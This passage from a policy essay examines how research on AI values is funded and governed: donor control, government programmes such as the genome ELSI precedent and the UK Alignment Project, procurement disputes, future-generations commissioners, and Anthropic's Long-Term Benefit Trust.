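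| A citizens' panel | A representative group of people chooses the questions | Somebody has to pay for the panel and brief it |

Having many funders would do the most to give researchers independence, but AI safety funding is highly concentrated. The 13 funders in Manifund's digest expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with more than half coming from Coefficient. By a standard measure, the sum of the squares of the funders' shares, funding is about as concentrated as if three funders each gave a third. These are rough estimates with some double counting, and little of the money is for values research. They may also overstate the variety of funders, since some of the same people give through several funds. Moskovitz, for instance, is providing $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

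Disclosure is easier, and donors could start immediately. Dung regards it as necessary but insufficient, because revealing an unreasonable value judgement doesn't make it reasonable. Open data has a similar limit, since critics can reanalyse a survey about future people but can't find out how respondents would have answered questions it left out.

That is a reason to let citizens help set the questions. Dung suggests demographically representative panels of citizens who hear from experts and then deliberate together. A panel reduces the donor's power when it is greatest, before anyone has chosen a method or hired a team. It would also guard against an altruistic donor's mistakes, at least those about living people's preferences.

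A panel might undo the purpose of the gift, though. A representative group deciding how to spend $50 million on AI might well choose jobs or children's safety over people born in 2100, whom it can't represent without some special arrangement. Reich defends foundations on the grounds that they can support what majorities neglect. As a workable compromise, the donor could set the subject and let the panel choose the questions within it. The panel could ask, for example, whether AI systems should ever help people alive today make choices that their descendants can't reverse. The donor could still support a neglected subject but would give up some control over what the study finds.

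Donors should face stricter limits when they fund persuasion as well as research. A donor could keep the campaign's budget and staff separate from the study's, so that no researcher's salary depends on reaching a conclusion that is easy to promote. The campaign could also name its backers whenever it approaches a company, as lobbyists in many countries must when they approach officials.

A donor who pays for the decision itself should give up the most control. An independent body could hold the money, recruit the assembly and choose the experts, and the donor would pay in full before the assembly first met. If the donor could still withdraw funding after seeing the draft verdict, the members would only be advising the donor, however carefully they were selected.

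## What governments fund and what they buy

Governments can make the people who benefit from research pay for it. In the earlier example, where $1,000 of research would benefit 10,000 people by 20 cents each, a tax of 10 cents each raises the $1,000 and leaves everyone 10 cents better off. Tax is compulsory, so nobody can leave the others to pay. Unlike a foundation, a government is accountable to voters, who may dislike how it spends the money.

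But research on AI values benefits people all over the world, while governments raise and spend money nationally. In the earlier worked example, where the best level of spending is $100 million, a country that received 3 per cent of the benefit and considered only that share would spend $90,000. Ten such countries acting together would spend $9 million, though each would then have a reason to drop out. A powerful state might still act alone, but the example Blomquist and colleagues give is of a state enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests. That would help other countries only where their interests matched.

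Politicians also have reason to prefer research that produces results before the next election, and their successors may cancel what they started. This makes it hard for researchers to plan long projects, such as a study of what AI systems owe to future generations. In 2024 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency, awarded $2.72 million to five colleges and universities for research centres on the ethical and social implications of AI. In April 2025, under a new president, the agency terminated more than 1,400 grants.

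One may also doubt whether a liberal state should sponsor answers about values at all. Thomas Jefferson wrote in Virginia's statute for religious freedom that it is "sinful and tyrannical" to make people pay to spread opinions they don't believe. Someone who thinks an assistant should write whatever its user asks for might say the same about a tax-funded study that recommends otherwise. The usual reply is that a state can pay for an inquiry without endorsing its conclusions. States have long paid philosophers' salaries without adopting their philosophies, and they generally let other academics choose which projects to support. That reply seems right for research, but less so once officials require companies to follow the results.

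### Five per cent for ethics

The main precedent comes from the Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA from 1990 to 2003. Many people feared that employers and insurers would use genetic tests against them, and remembered that eugenics had led American states to sterilise people by force. In October 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the project's first director at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of the project's budget would go to studying its effects on society. The programme became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications.

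*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes how this research was funded. The research began with 3 per cent of the NIH genome budget, and its share rose to 5 per cent in 1991. The Department of Energy, which ran the genome project jointly with the NIH, gave 3 per cent of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore told an official that setting money aside would signal whether the department was serious. In 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum at the NIH.

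Researchers applied for grants much as other scientists did, and a joint working group of outside experts set priorities and ran task forces on subjects such as insurance. *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* (Hanna, 1995) lists some of the grants. One team received $518,097 to study how a complete genome map would affect insurance. Another received $260,991 to study theological questions, so the American government could evidently fund work on theology without taking a position on it.

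By the end of fiscal year 1999, the genome institute had spent more than $58 million on the programme and the Department of Energy $18.2 million. The programme continued after the project it came from ended, and ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts the 5 per cent at $23.53 million in fiscal year 2023. The Department of Energy, which the 1993 law didn't cover, eventually closed its smaller programme. This is only one case, but it suggests a share fixed by law protects research better than an official's promise.

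A fixed share isn't based on what the research is worth, though. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the working group in 1996, called the split between 95 per cent for science and 5 per cent for its social consequences absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?" Samuelson's condition supports neither split, because it doesn't take into account how much is spent on the science.

### What the money changed

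When the programme began, little had been written about the social effects of a new technology beyond some narrow technical assessments. Thirty years later there were thousands of articles and several generations of trained researchers. Dolan and colleagues also credit this work with influencing American law. A 1996 law stopped health insurers from treating a genetic prediction as a pre-existing condition in someone who wasn't ill, and a 2008 law banned several kinds of genetic discrimination. Findings from the programme informed a report that became part of the evidence in the case where the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad Genetics over gene patents. Researchers also improved consent forms and the rules for sharing genetic data.

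Such laws have many causes, and nobody knows which of them Congress would have passed anyway. The genome institute also funds the centre where Dolan works. Still, the list is much longer than any that could yet be compiled for research on AI values, and most of the items on it protect people who took no part in the experiments.

Critics complained that the programme responded to the science but never influenced its direction. Some of Watson's contemporaries regarded the programme as an "unavoidable political tax" that he accepted so that the sequencing could go ahead. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later led the working group, reported that Watson had implied he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". But people who worked closely with him told Hanna that he sincerely believed in the programme.

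Hanna thought the programme's basic flaw was that it had no authority over policy and no clear way to tell policymakers what it had learned. Grant holders published in academic journals that few officials read. In an abstract, one grant holder relied on "a general audience of intelligent readers" to absorb the facts. The first grants, nearly $900,000 in all, went to eight white men who were already specialists in the subject. Peer review could check the quality of each proposal but couldn't ensure that anyone had requested the most important proposals.

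One neglected subject was the genome project itself. Hanna found only one grant directly about its effects on science, $100,000 in 1992 for a study of links between universities and industry. Meanwhile, a dispute over patenting genes and questions about officials' conflicts of interest contributed to Watson's resignation. A programme that funded research on AI values from an AI budget might similarly support studies of how assistants should treat tenants but avoid the question of whether the agency should fund those assistants.

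The working group, which came closest to steering, didn't last. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for an anthology on the genetics of behaviour. Andrews resigned, accusing the genome centre of interfering in the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission. After an outside review the remaining members resigned too, and the advisory groups that followed mostly analysed grants and suggested priorities. Dolan and colleagues also set out a more favourable reading, in which the policy work moved to other government committees, though few of those were truly independent of the NIH either.

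An independent commission might have done better. In the early 1980s, a presidential commission reported on gene therapy and explained clearly why altering a patient's body cells differs from altering cells that pass changes on to children. The NIH committee that oversaw such experiments accepted the commission's main recommendation in 1983 and had detailed guidance in place by 1986. But the same commission's report on genetic screening went unused for eight years, until the discovery of the gene for cystic fibrosis made the subject urgent. Thomas Murray, a member of the ELSI working group, warned in 1992 that experts "lack the moral and political authority to decide what ought to be done". A commission has more of that authority than a group of grant holders, but its advice has an effect only if people in power want it.

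The 5 per cent rule would also achieve less for AI than it did for the genome, because companies pay for most AI development. If a government spent $1 billion a year on AI research, the rule would set aside $50 million, but companies would not have to contribute unless the government also imposed a levy.

### Public programmes on AI and values

Several governments pay for research on the ethical and social side of AI. Most of the sums are small, and the programmes differ in how closely they relate to choosing values for AI.

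| Programme | Public money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| BRAID, United Kingdom, 2022–2028 | £15.9 million | Arts and humanities research on responsible AI |
| ELSA Labs, Netherlands, from 2022 | More than €10 million | Five groups that study ethical, legal and social aspects of AI in use |
| Fairness in AI, United States, from 2019 | Up to $10 million, matched by Amazon | Research on bias in AI systems |
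| VALAWAI, European Union, from 2022 | From a scheme with grants of up to about €4 million | Software that takes account of human values |
| Humanities and AI sandpits, Canada, UK and US, 2026 | £780,000 and C$1 million | Up to five teams of humanities scholars and engineers |
| ASIMOV, United States, from 2024 | Not published | Tests of whether autonomous weapons can follow ethical norms |

The Dutch programme grew directly out of the genome programme. In 2001 the Netherlands set aside 4 per cent of a €189 million genomics budget for social and ethical questions, and the ELSA Labs are named after ELSA, the European version of ELSI. Sweden's main programme on AI and society, WASP-HS, has a budget of up to 660 million kronor (very roughly €60 million) over ten years. That is more than any government in the table has announced, but the money comes from the Wallenberg family's foundations, not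 taxpayers.

The American fairness programme mostly concerned problems like Ted's biased résumé screener. Amazon had a commercial interest in these problems, having abandoned its own recruiting tool because it marked down women. The National Science Foundation chose the projects without Amazon, but the legal scholar Yochai Benkler objected in 2019 that paying for half the programme still gave the company influence over the field. The money probably helped non-users such as rejected applicants, but it funded work whose goal almost everyone already agreed on.

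Funders that bring in the humanities often want something an engineer can use. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence humanities sandpits*, a British funding call, was open only to people who had attended a workshop in Montreal in February 2026. Each British team could receive up to £125,000 and each Canadian team up to C$200,000 for 18 months' work. Each team had to produce at least one practical output, such as a test of how well a system handles different cultural contexts or a training method that helps it represent several points of view. A project that taught an assistant to describe a neighbour's side of a quarrel would fit the call well, but one that only worked out how much weight that side deserves would not, although engineers would need that answer too.

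The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is trying to measure ethics directly through its ASIMOV programme. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, with recipients including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. The recipients are building simulated military scenarios of increasing ethical difficulty to test whether an autonomous weapon would behave acceptably in each. DARPA's programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme in two phases.

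Civilians near a battlefield have far more to lose from a badly chosen rule than a tenant's neighbour does, so this programme puts public money into some of the most serious questions about non-users. But DARPA takes the values from military personnel, defining them as the principles or qualities that guide their decisions during operations. It also treats following the commander's intent, which is direct alignment, as a key part of the work. A weapon could follow its commander's intent perfectly and still do something that the people underneath it, and most of humanity, would condemn. An advisory group on ethical, legal and social implications guides the programme. DARPA also intends to make the tools public, so outsiders may be able to check how the tests treat such cases.

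### What the Alignment Project covers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government, runs a much larger fund called the Alignment Project. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million and reached £27 million in February 2026. UK AISI says the fund's backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropic funders, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

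UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If all £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000, more than half the total the sandpits offered British teams.

Very little of this seems to concern which values AI should have. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Both presuppose that we already know which actions those are. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides the work into eleven areas, including cryptography, learning theory, interpretability and AI control. None of the eleven is philosophy, law or public consultation,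 and a study of what people value would most likely fall under cognitive science.

The projects that the funders describe individually follow the same pattern. In one, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is building a system that proposes hypotheses and checks them in plain language, and in another, physicists at Stanford want to make the results of training more predictable. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects, each with $165,000 for a year. One of them estimates the chance of failures too rare for ordinary testing to find.

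The project closest to values research is by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. They are modelling how a system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences, what trade-offs that creates, and what institutions and rules should surround AI systems. A theory of those rules could cover people other than the user. Even if three of the 60 projects turned out to be mainly about choosing values, they would account for only about £1.4 million at the average grant.

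The fund never promised to settle disputes about values, so it would be unfair to call this a failing. The British government's reasons for backing the fund explain its emphasis. At the launch, the government described trust as one of the largest barriers to the adoption of AI and said that solving alignment would maintain Britain's competitive edge. AI that reliably does what its operators intend brings a country growth and better public services, whichever values those operators hold. A government can justify research on such AI to taxpayers more easily than research on what an assistant owes a neighbour in Kenya, because it has a national benefit as well as a global one.

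The application rules would have put off some values researchers anyway. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for "clear, tangible outputs", and the programme normally pays monthly in arrears as projects report on their milestones. A large university can wait for the money, but waiting is harder for a small group studying whether people share any view of the tenant's letter. The group may have nothing tangible to show for months, and may finally report that people share no such view.

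OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund and more than seven times what it spent on its ten democratic grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, and that outsiders can pursue conceptual ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans. This argument applies at least as well to philosophy as to complexity theory. OpenAI also says that its money doesn't influence how the fund selects projects. The guidance allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria, but OpenAI joined late and paid for proposals that reviewers had already vetted, so it had little chance to steer them.

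The fund is also less secure than the 5 per cent for genome ethics, which can't be ended without repealing a law. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. By August UK AISI had closed applications and announced that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Governments as customers

Governments can also write values into the contracts under which they buy AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Contracts must require the supplier to pay for switching off a model if the government cancels because the model didn't meet these requirements. A company can partly satisfy the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as its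 model specification, which gives it a commercial reason to write and disclose one.

Most people would like a government assistant to be truthful and not to take sides, but they disagree about what counts as taking sides. The order settles part of that disagreement by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favour. Another president could keep the word "neutral" and reverse the examples. A company that wants to sell to both administrations would benefit from making its model's values easy to change, as the sceptics about AI character predicted.

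The order may still have led to some research. Within a few months, OpenAI and Anthropic each published work on measuring political bias in their models, and Anthropic released its test for anyone to use. Both companies had other reasons to do this work, including complaints from ordinary users, so it is unclear how much the prospect of federal contracts influenced them.

A larger dispute began over what the American armed forces could do with Claude. In July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On February 27 the president told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence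 secretary announced that he would designate it a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours of the president's announcement, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it.

The department had a serious argument that the elected government, not Anthropic, should decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, in The Cipher Brief, makes the practical argument that a model too restricted to perform in combat is a liability. In Anthropic's favor, the law on surveillance predates AI that can read everybody's data at once, and a company that thinks its model is too unreliable to choose targets has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. The people whom the state might watch or shoot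 have the most at stake, but they were not parties to the contract.

The dispute counts against the idea that nobody pays for AI values. The American government was prepared to spend up to $200 million with one supplier, more than five times the funding for the whole Alignment Project, and to withdraw it over two rules about how a model could be used. Anthropic was prepared to lose the money to keep those rules, which mainly protect people who don't use the model. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend, so a company can win customers by protecting other people if the dispute gets prominent news coverage.

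But the department was paying for a product that followed the department's own answer, and it didn't commission anyone to find out whether that answer was right. This kind of purchase encourages research on how to comply and how to prove it. It gives a supplier no reason to question what the buyer wants, and some reason not to. Large customers will therefore pay for the particular values they care about, but few pay for open inquiry on behalf of people outside the deal.

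Governments could use the same power for those people. A city housing department that bought an assistant to help tenants with complaints could require it to ask for the neighbour's side before drafting anything serious. Companies competing for the contract would have a reason to study how to do this well. Before putting this requirement in a contract, the department would have to find out what a fair letter looks like.

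## How future people can be represented

People who will be born in 2100 may live with the results of choices that companies make about AI now. Nobody can ask them about those choices, whereas a city that wants a fair rule for complaints about neighbours can ask some of the neighbours.

Future people can't buy a more considerate assistant or vote out a minister who ignores them. They can't bargain either, because they have nothing to offer people today or withhold from them. Living people have occasionally gone to court for them. *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (Krajnyák, 2023) lists the Minors Oposa case among the best-known examples. In that 1993 case, the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of their own generation and later ones. But the children's lawyers chose the arguments, and later generations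 could not have dismissed them for choosing badly.

A government can make future people pay for research without their consent, for example by borrowing $50 million and leaving later taxpayers to repay it. But this doesn't settle who speaks for them. Suppose two groups receive $25 million each and both claim to speak for people born in 2100. One urges AI companies to move fast so that those people inherit cures for disease, while the other urges them to move slowly so that those people still have choices open to them. More money would improve both groups' reports, but it couldn't show which group the people of 2100 would have picked. Somebody alive today has to choose a representative and decide what that representative may do.

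### Four public offices

Several countries have tried this, mostly with the environment in mind.

| Institution | Strongest power | Money and independence | A decision it tried to influence | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Time to prepare an opinion on a bill | Own line in parliament's budget; five-year term | Helped to design a mandatory pension law | Closed after one term, in 2006 |
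| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Investigating complaints and challenging official decisions | About 40 staff; elected by two-thirds of parliament | Opposed a power station near a World Heritage site, which nobody built | Became a deputy's post in 2012 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Replying to the government's report on the future | 17 members of parliament, paid from its budget | Backed a public rewrite of the off-road traffic law, which stalled | Still working after more than 30 years |
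| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Recommendations that public bodies must answer | Roughly £1.6 million a year from the Welsh government; seven-year term | Opposed a motorway, which the first minister rejected | Still working |

Israel's commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, had good access to information. According to the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), which includes the 2001 law, parliament had to send him every bill, and he could demand documents from ministries, local authorities and state companies. A minister could refuse only on grounds such as national security. Parliament had to attach a summary of his opinion to the bill before members voted. To keep the post out of party politics, the law barred anyone who had been active in a party in the previous two years.

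Shoham could also ask for enough time to prepare his opinion, which in practice let him delay a bill. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes him as saying that he rarely used this power, and only behind the scenes, because it risked antagonising everybody. The World Future Council, a campaigning foundation, still thought this power amounted to an informal veto, according to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*.

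His work on pensions suited the job, since the crisis in Israel's pension funds came from earlier mistakes about future trends. But he was one member of a steering committee, so it is hard to say how much he contributed to the law. Members of parliament complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. One objected that it had moved from supplying facts to "determining morally what is good and what is bad". An office that represented future people in decisions about AI values would make moral judgments in almost all of its work, so it should expect the same complaint sooner.

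According to a poster from the Converge project, Hungary's parliament created its office in 2007 after a campaign by the nonprofit Protect the Future, and the first commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, had about 40 staff by the end of 2008. In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), he says he handled about 200 substantial complaints a year. His way of representing the unborn was "more pragmatic than philosophical". He trusted local communities to know their own environmental problems and thought open discussion would filter out selfish and short-sighted interests. One of his cases concerned a straw-burning power station planned near the Tokaj wine region.

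A party won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 and wrote a new constitution. From 2012 a single chief ombudsman took over the separate offices, and Fülöp's post became that of a deputy. He resigned, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman* by AJBH, the ombudsman's own office. Support from hundreds of civic groups and some religious organisations had kept the post from being abolished entirely. The rule that the commissioner be elected by a two-thirds vote was meant to keep the post out of ordinary politics, but it could not protect the post from a government that had two-thirds of the votes.

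Finland's committee has lasted much longer, perhaps because its members are elected politicians and it rarely handles bills. In 2013 it supported an experiment in which the public helped rewrite the law on snowmobiles and other off-road vehicles. The government never took the result to parliament.

The Welsh commissioner has more influence, because a 2015 Act requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner reviews how well they do this and can make recommendations, and a body that rejects one must publicly explain why. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. A planning inspector recommended building it, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in 2019. He gave environmental damage more weight than the inspector had, but he also thought the road cost too much, so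 he might have rejected it even without Howe's opposition.

In these four cases, the offices that could obstruct the government closed or shrank, and the ones that mainly advise survived. Four cases can't establish a rule, and Hungary's new constitution weakened other independent bodies too. But anyone designing a powerful office should plan for conflict with the people who can abolish it.

The United Nations has only advised governments to take the interests of later generations into account. Its members did so in September 2024 in the Declaration on Future Generations, which is not binding and is due for review in 2028. The declaration creates no office and merely takes note of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a special envoy.

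### Experiments with later generations

Laboratory experiments can measure what people leave for later "generations", which these offices can't, because in the laboratory those generations arrive within days. In one such experiment, reported in *Cooperating with the Future* (*Nature*, 2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave groups of five people a pool of 100 units, worth real money, and let each person take up to 20. If a group took no more than 50 in total, the researchers refilled the pool for the next group, so a sustainable share was 10 units each. If it took more, every later group got nothing.

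When people decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, although most of them took no more than their share. In another version, each person proposed an amount and everyone received the median of the five proposals. Those groups consistently preserved the pool.

A simplified calculation shows why the vote matters so much. It assumes that each person has a one in three chance of wanting 20 units and otherwise wants 10. Without a vote, the pool survives only if all five people want 10, which happens in about 13 per cent of groups. A vote raises this to about 79 per cent, because only three of the five need to want 10. The real voters did even better, and Hauser and colleagues found that the vote also reassured people who were willing to hold back as long as others did.

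In a third version, the vote bound only three of the five people, and the pool usually ran out. This result counts against relying on voluntary agreements among AI companies to prevent harms that any one company can cause alone.

Nobody in this experiment represented later groups. Most participants were willing to limit what they took, and needed only a way to make the rest do the same. But they knew exactly how much they could take without harming anyone. Nobody knows which model specification would leave the people of 2100 as well off as possible, so a majority with the same good intentions might still fail.

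*Negotiating with the Future* (2017), by Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, tested representation more directly as part of Japanese research called Future Design. Groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and one that preserved the earnings of later groups. The sustainable option was chosen by 28 per cent of groups, rising to 60 per cent when one member was told to speak for later generations.

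The method has also been tried outside the laboratory. In 2015, residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, met in four groups to plan for 2060. Two groups planned as present-day residents, and two imagined already living in 2060. The groups then negotiated a joint list of policies, more than half of which came from the people who had imagined living in the future.

People asked to play a future citizen may say what they think the organisers want to hear. The laboratory groups also had an easy task, since they knew that later groups wanted money. Someone who represents the people of 2100 in a dispute about AI values first has to decide what those people will want, and two sincere players could give opposite answers. These studies are therefore good evidence that a spokesperson makes people pay attention to the future, but they provide little evidence about whether the spokesperson will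 be right.

### Can anyone speak for people who don't exist?

The residents of Yahaba imagined 2060 with the ideas of 2015. Similarly, someone appointed in London in 1850 to represent the twenty-first century might have asked for a larger empire. A common reply is that representatives should protect future people's freedom to choose, whatever they turn out to want. A representative who only checks whether a rule can be undone has to guess much less about what future people will want. But favoring rules that can be undone is still a value judgment, since many people want some of today's rules, such as the ban on slavery, to be as hard to undo as possible.

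Future people also can't dismiss a trustee who represents them badly. Time partly solves this, because a child who is five in 2026 will be able to vote in 2040 and can then judge what trustees did in the 2020s. Trustees could make this easier by publishing their reasons and predictions. But that judgment will come too late for a mistake that has become permanent by 2040, which is the kind a trustee most needs to avoid.

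A third worry is that representing future people could be unfair to people alive today. Future people may be much richer. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, average income in 2101 will be more than four times what it is in 2026, and an advocate who always asks for more on behalf of the future would be taking from poorer people to give to richer ones. This suggests that trustees should concentrate on losses that money can't repair, since wealthier descendants couldn't make up for those themselves. It is also unfair to expect today's voters to obey an office they didn't elect. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the four public offices, because parliaments created them and kept the power to decide, but it is a serious objection to giving an office a veto.

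The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a stranger difficulty in 1984, now known as the non-identity problem. Who gets born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive a child, and large policies change both. A careless policy on AI might lead to a duller and less free society in 2150 than a careful one would have, but by then probably nobody alive would have existed under the careful policy. If their lives are still worth living, none of them can say that carelessness made them worse off, so it is unclear whose interests the trustee was defending.

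One answer is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person. If the same number of people will live either way, it is better that they live well, whoever they are. Others argue that people can have a valid complaint about how earlier generations treated them even if they owe their existence to that treatment, for example if they are born into a society that denies them basic rights. A trustee can also act for whoever comes to hold a position, as a lawyer can protect an inheritance for grandchildren not yet conceived. Philosophers still disagree about which answer is best, which matters most when a policy would change how many people exist. In a dispute over an assistant's honesty, any of these answers gives the trustee a reason to care about future people.

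Values raise another version of the problem. If assistants encourage people to be content with whatever their AI decides, people in 2150 may sincerely approve of the arrangement. A trustee who tries to predict what they will want could then recommend almost anything, because the recommendation helps to produce the approval. Fülöp's pragmatic approach partly avoids this by focusing on the near future, for which he thinks we have a stronger responsibility. Many of the people affected are already alive, so they can say what they hope to be free to decide later.

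### A trustee in the room

Suppose an AI company wants to revise its model specification so that its model helps any lawful government write laws that later parliaments can't repeal. Lawyers and customers have views on this. A trustee for future people could have one or more of four powers.

The mildest option is to commission research. The trustee could pay historians to study how often such laws had bad results and how people eventually got rid of them. The trustee would need a budget that the company can't cut when it dislikes a question. Every other company could use the research too. But the company could still go ahead, whatever the study found.

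If the trustee could publish objections, the company would have to defend its decision in public, as Welsh public bodies do. This would cost little, and the company would still make the final decision. It works only if somebody reads the objection and cares about it, which is less likely when the objection is to a clause about constitutional law than when it is to a motorway.

The third power is to delay the change, which would give critics time to respond. In an invented example, the change earns the company $5 million a week and the trustee can delay it for six weeks, which would cost the company $30 million. The review has a 5 per cent chance of catching a mistake that would cost later generations $1 billion, so its expected benefit is $50 million. The delay seems worthwhile, but the company bears the cost and other people get the benefit, so the company will look for a way around the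 trustee unless its charter or the law stops it.

The calculation also depends on how much a future dollar counts. If the harm would come in 50 years, a discount rate of 1 per cent a year reduces the benefit to about $30 million, and the delay barely covers its cost. At 10 per cent, the benefit is less than half a million dollars. Whoever sets the discount rate therefore largely decides what the trustee can justify, and the company shouldn't set it.

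A veto is the strongest power and the hardest to defend. It lets an unelected trustee block changes to a product that millions of living people use. It can also keep in place a specification that is worse for future people than the proposed one, and it doesn't let the trustee make the company adopt something better. A reasonable design might give the trustee the first two powers over everything, the power to delay changes that would be hard to reverse, and no veto, except perhaps over changes that a public body had agreed in advance should never happen.

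### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial interest in the company, is the closest existing thing to a trustee for future people. Anthropic made the case for it in 2023, arguing that AI may create unusually large externalities and that directors who answer only to stockholders have little reason to consider them.

A share normally combines a claim on profits with a vote, but Anthropic separated the two. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust holds the only Class T share, which gives it no profits but lets it elect and remove most of the board. In practice, that is four of seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a company owned by the seven founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and so controls the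 election of the other three directors. People who bought shares on the stock market can't outvote the trust or the founders' company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trust's share has no expiry date, while the founders' share disappears once their company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

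The trustees can choose a majority of the board, which is a much stronger power than any of the four public offices had, but their influence over Claude's constitution is indirect. They choose the directors, who supervise the executives, who employ the people who write it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's filing denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. A trustee who disliked one clause could give advice and help to replace directors who ignored it, but sacking a director over one clause would be drastic.

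Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped to design the trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. They could presumably use this power to commission a study of what Claude owes to later generations. The company can refuse requests to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. One example, according to the pseudonymous forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, a much bigger event than an edit to a constitution. A Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), goes further, describing the trust as able to block important decisions.

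Outsiders had trouble checking which description was right because the agreement that governs the trust was still unpublished in October 2026. In a post, loops called on Anthropic to publish it, arguing that the public has an interest in who controls such capable models.

The trust also has no beneficiaries in the usual sense. A child whose money is held in trust can eventually sue a trustee who wastes it, but Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of particular people. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. They say members of the public cannot, so if the trustees neglected future people to please investors, only the investors and the company could take them to court. The 2023 design also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees'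 consent.

Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors. Zinner reports that they must first notify a board committee on nominations. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is joining that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The four current trustees made their careers in global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. A fifth, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined in January 2026 and left in August to become an Anthropic executive, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly, but trustees will find it harder to seem independent if the job can lead to a post at the company. A ban on such moves for a year or two, like the one that kept Israel's commissioner out of politics after leaving office, would be a simple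 improvement.

Anthropic did not set up the trust as an office for future generations, so it would be wrong to judge it as a failed one. Its purpose is the "long-term benefit of humanity", which includes both people alive now and people not yet born, and the trustees have to weigh the interests of both against those of stockholders. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer it as an example for others.

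### Few proposals for AI

Few proposals would give future people a representative in decisions about AI values, and none has produced a working office. Most of the detailed ideas concern governments in general. *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), by Tyler John and William MacAskill, suggests, among other things, that legislatures publish "posterity impact" statements on new laws and convene randomly selected citizens to speak for future generations. An AI company could adopt the first idea now by publishing, with each new version of its specification, a page explaining which changes would be hard to undo. It could adopt the second by adding a Yahaba-style group to the public consultations that some companies already run.

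Existing offices could also do more with the powers they have. The Welsh commissioner has no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, but oversees Welsh public bodies. If a Welsh health board buys an AI assistant for its patients, the 2015 Act already obliges the board to think about the long term, and the commissioner could ask how it did so.

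## Prizes, research organisations and pooled funding

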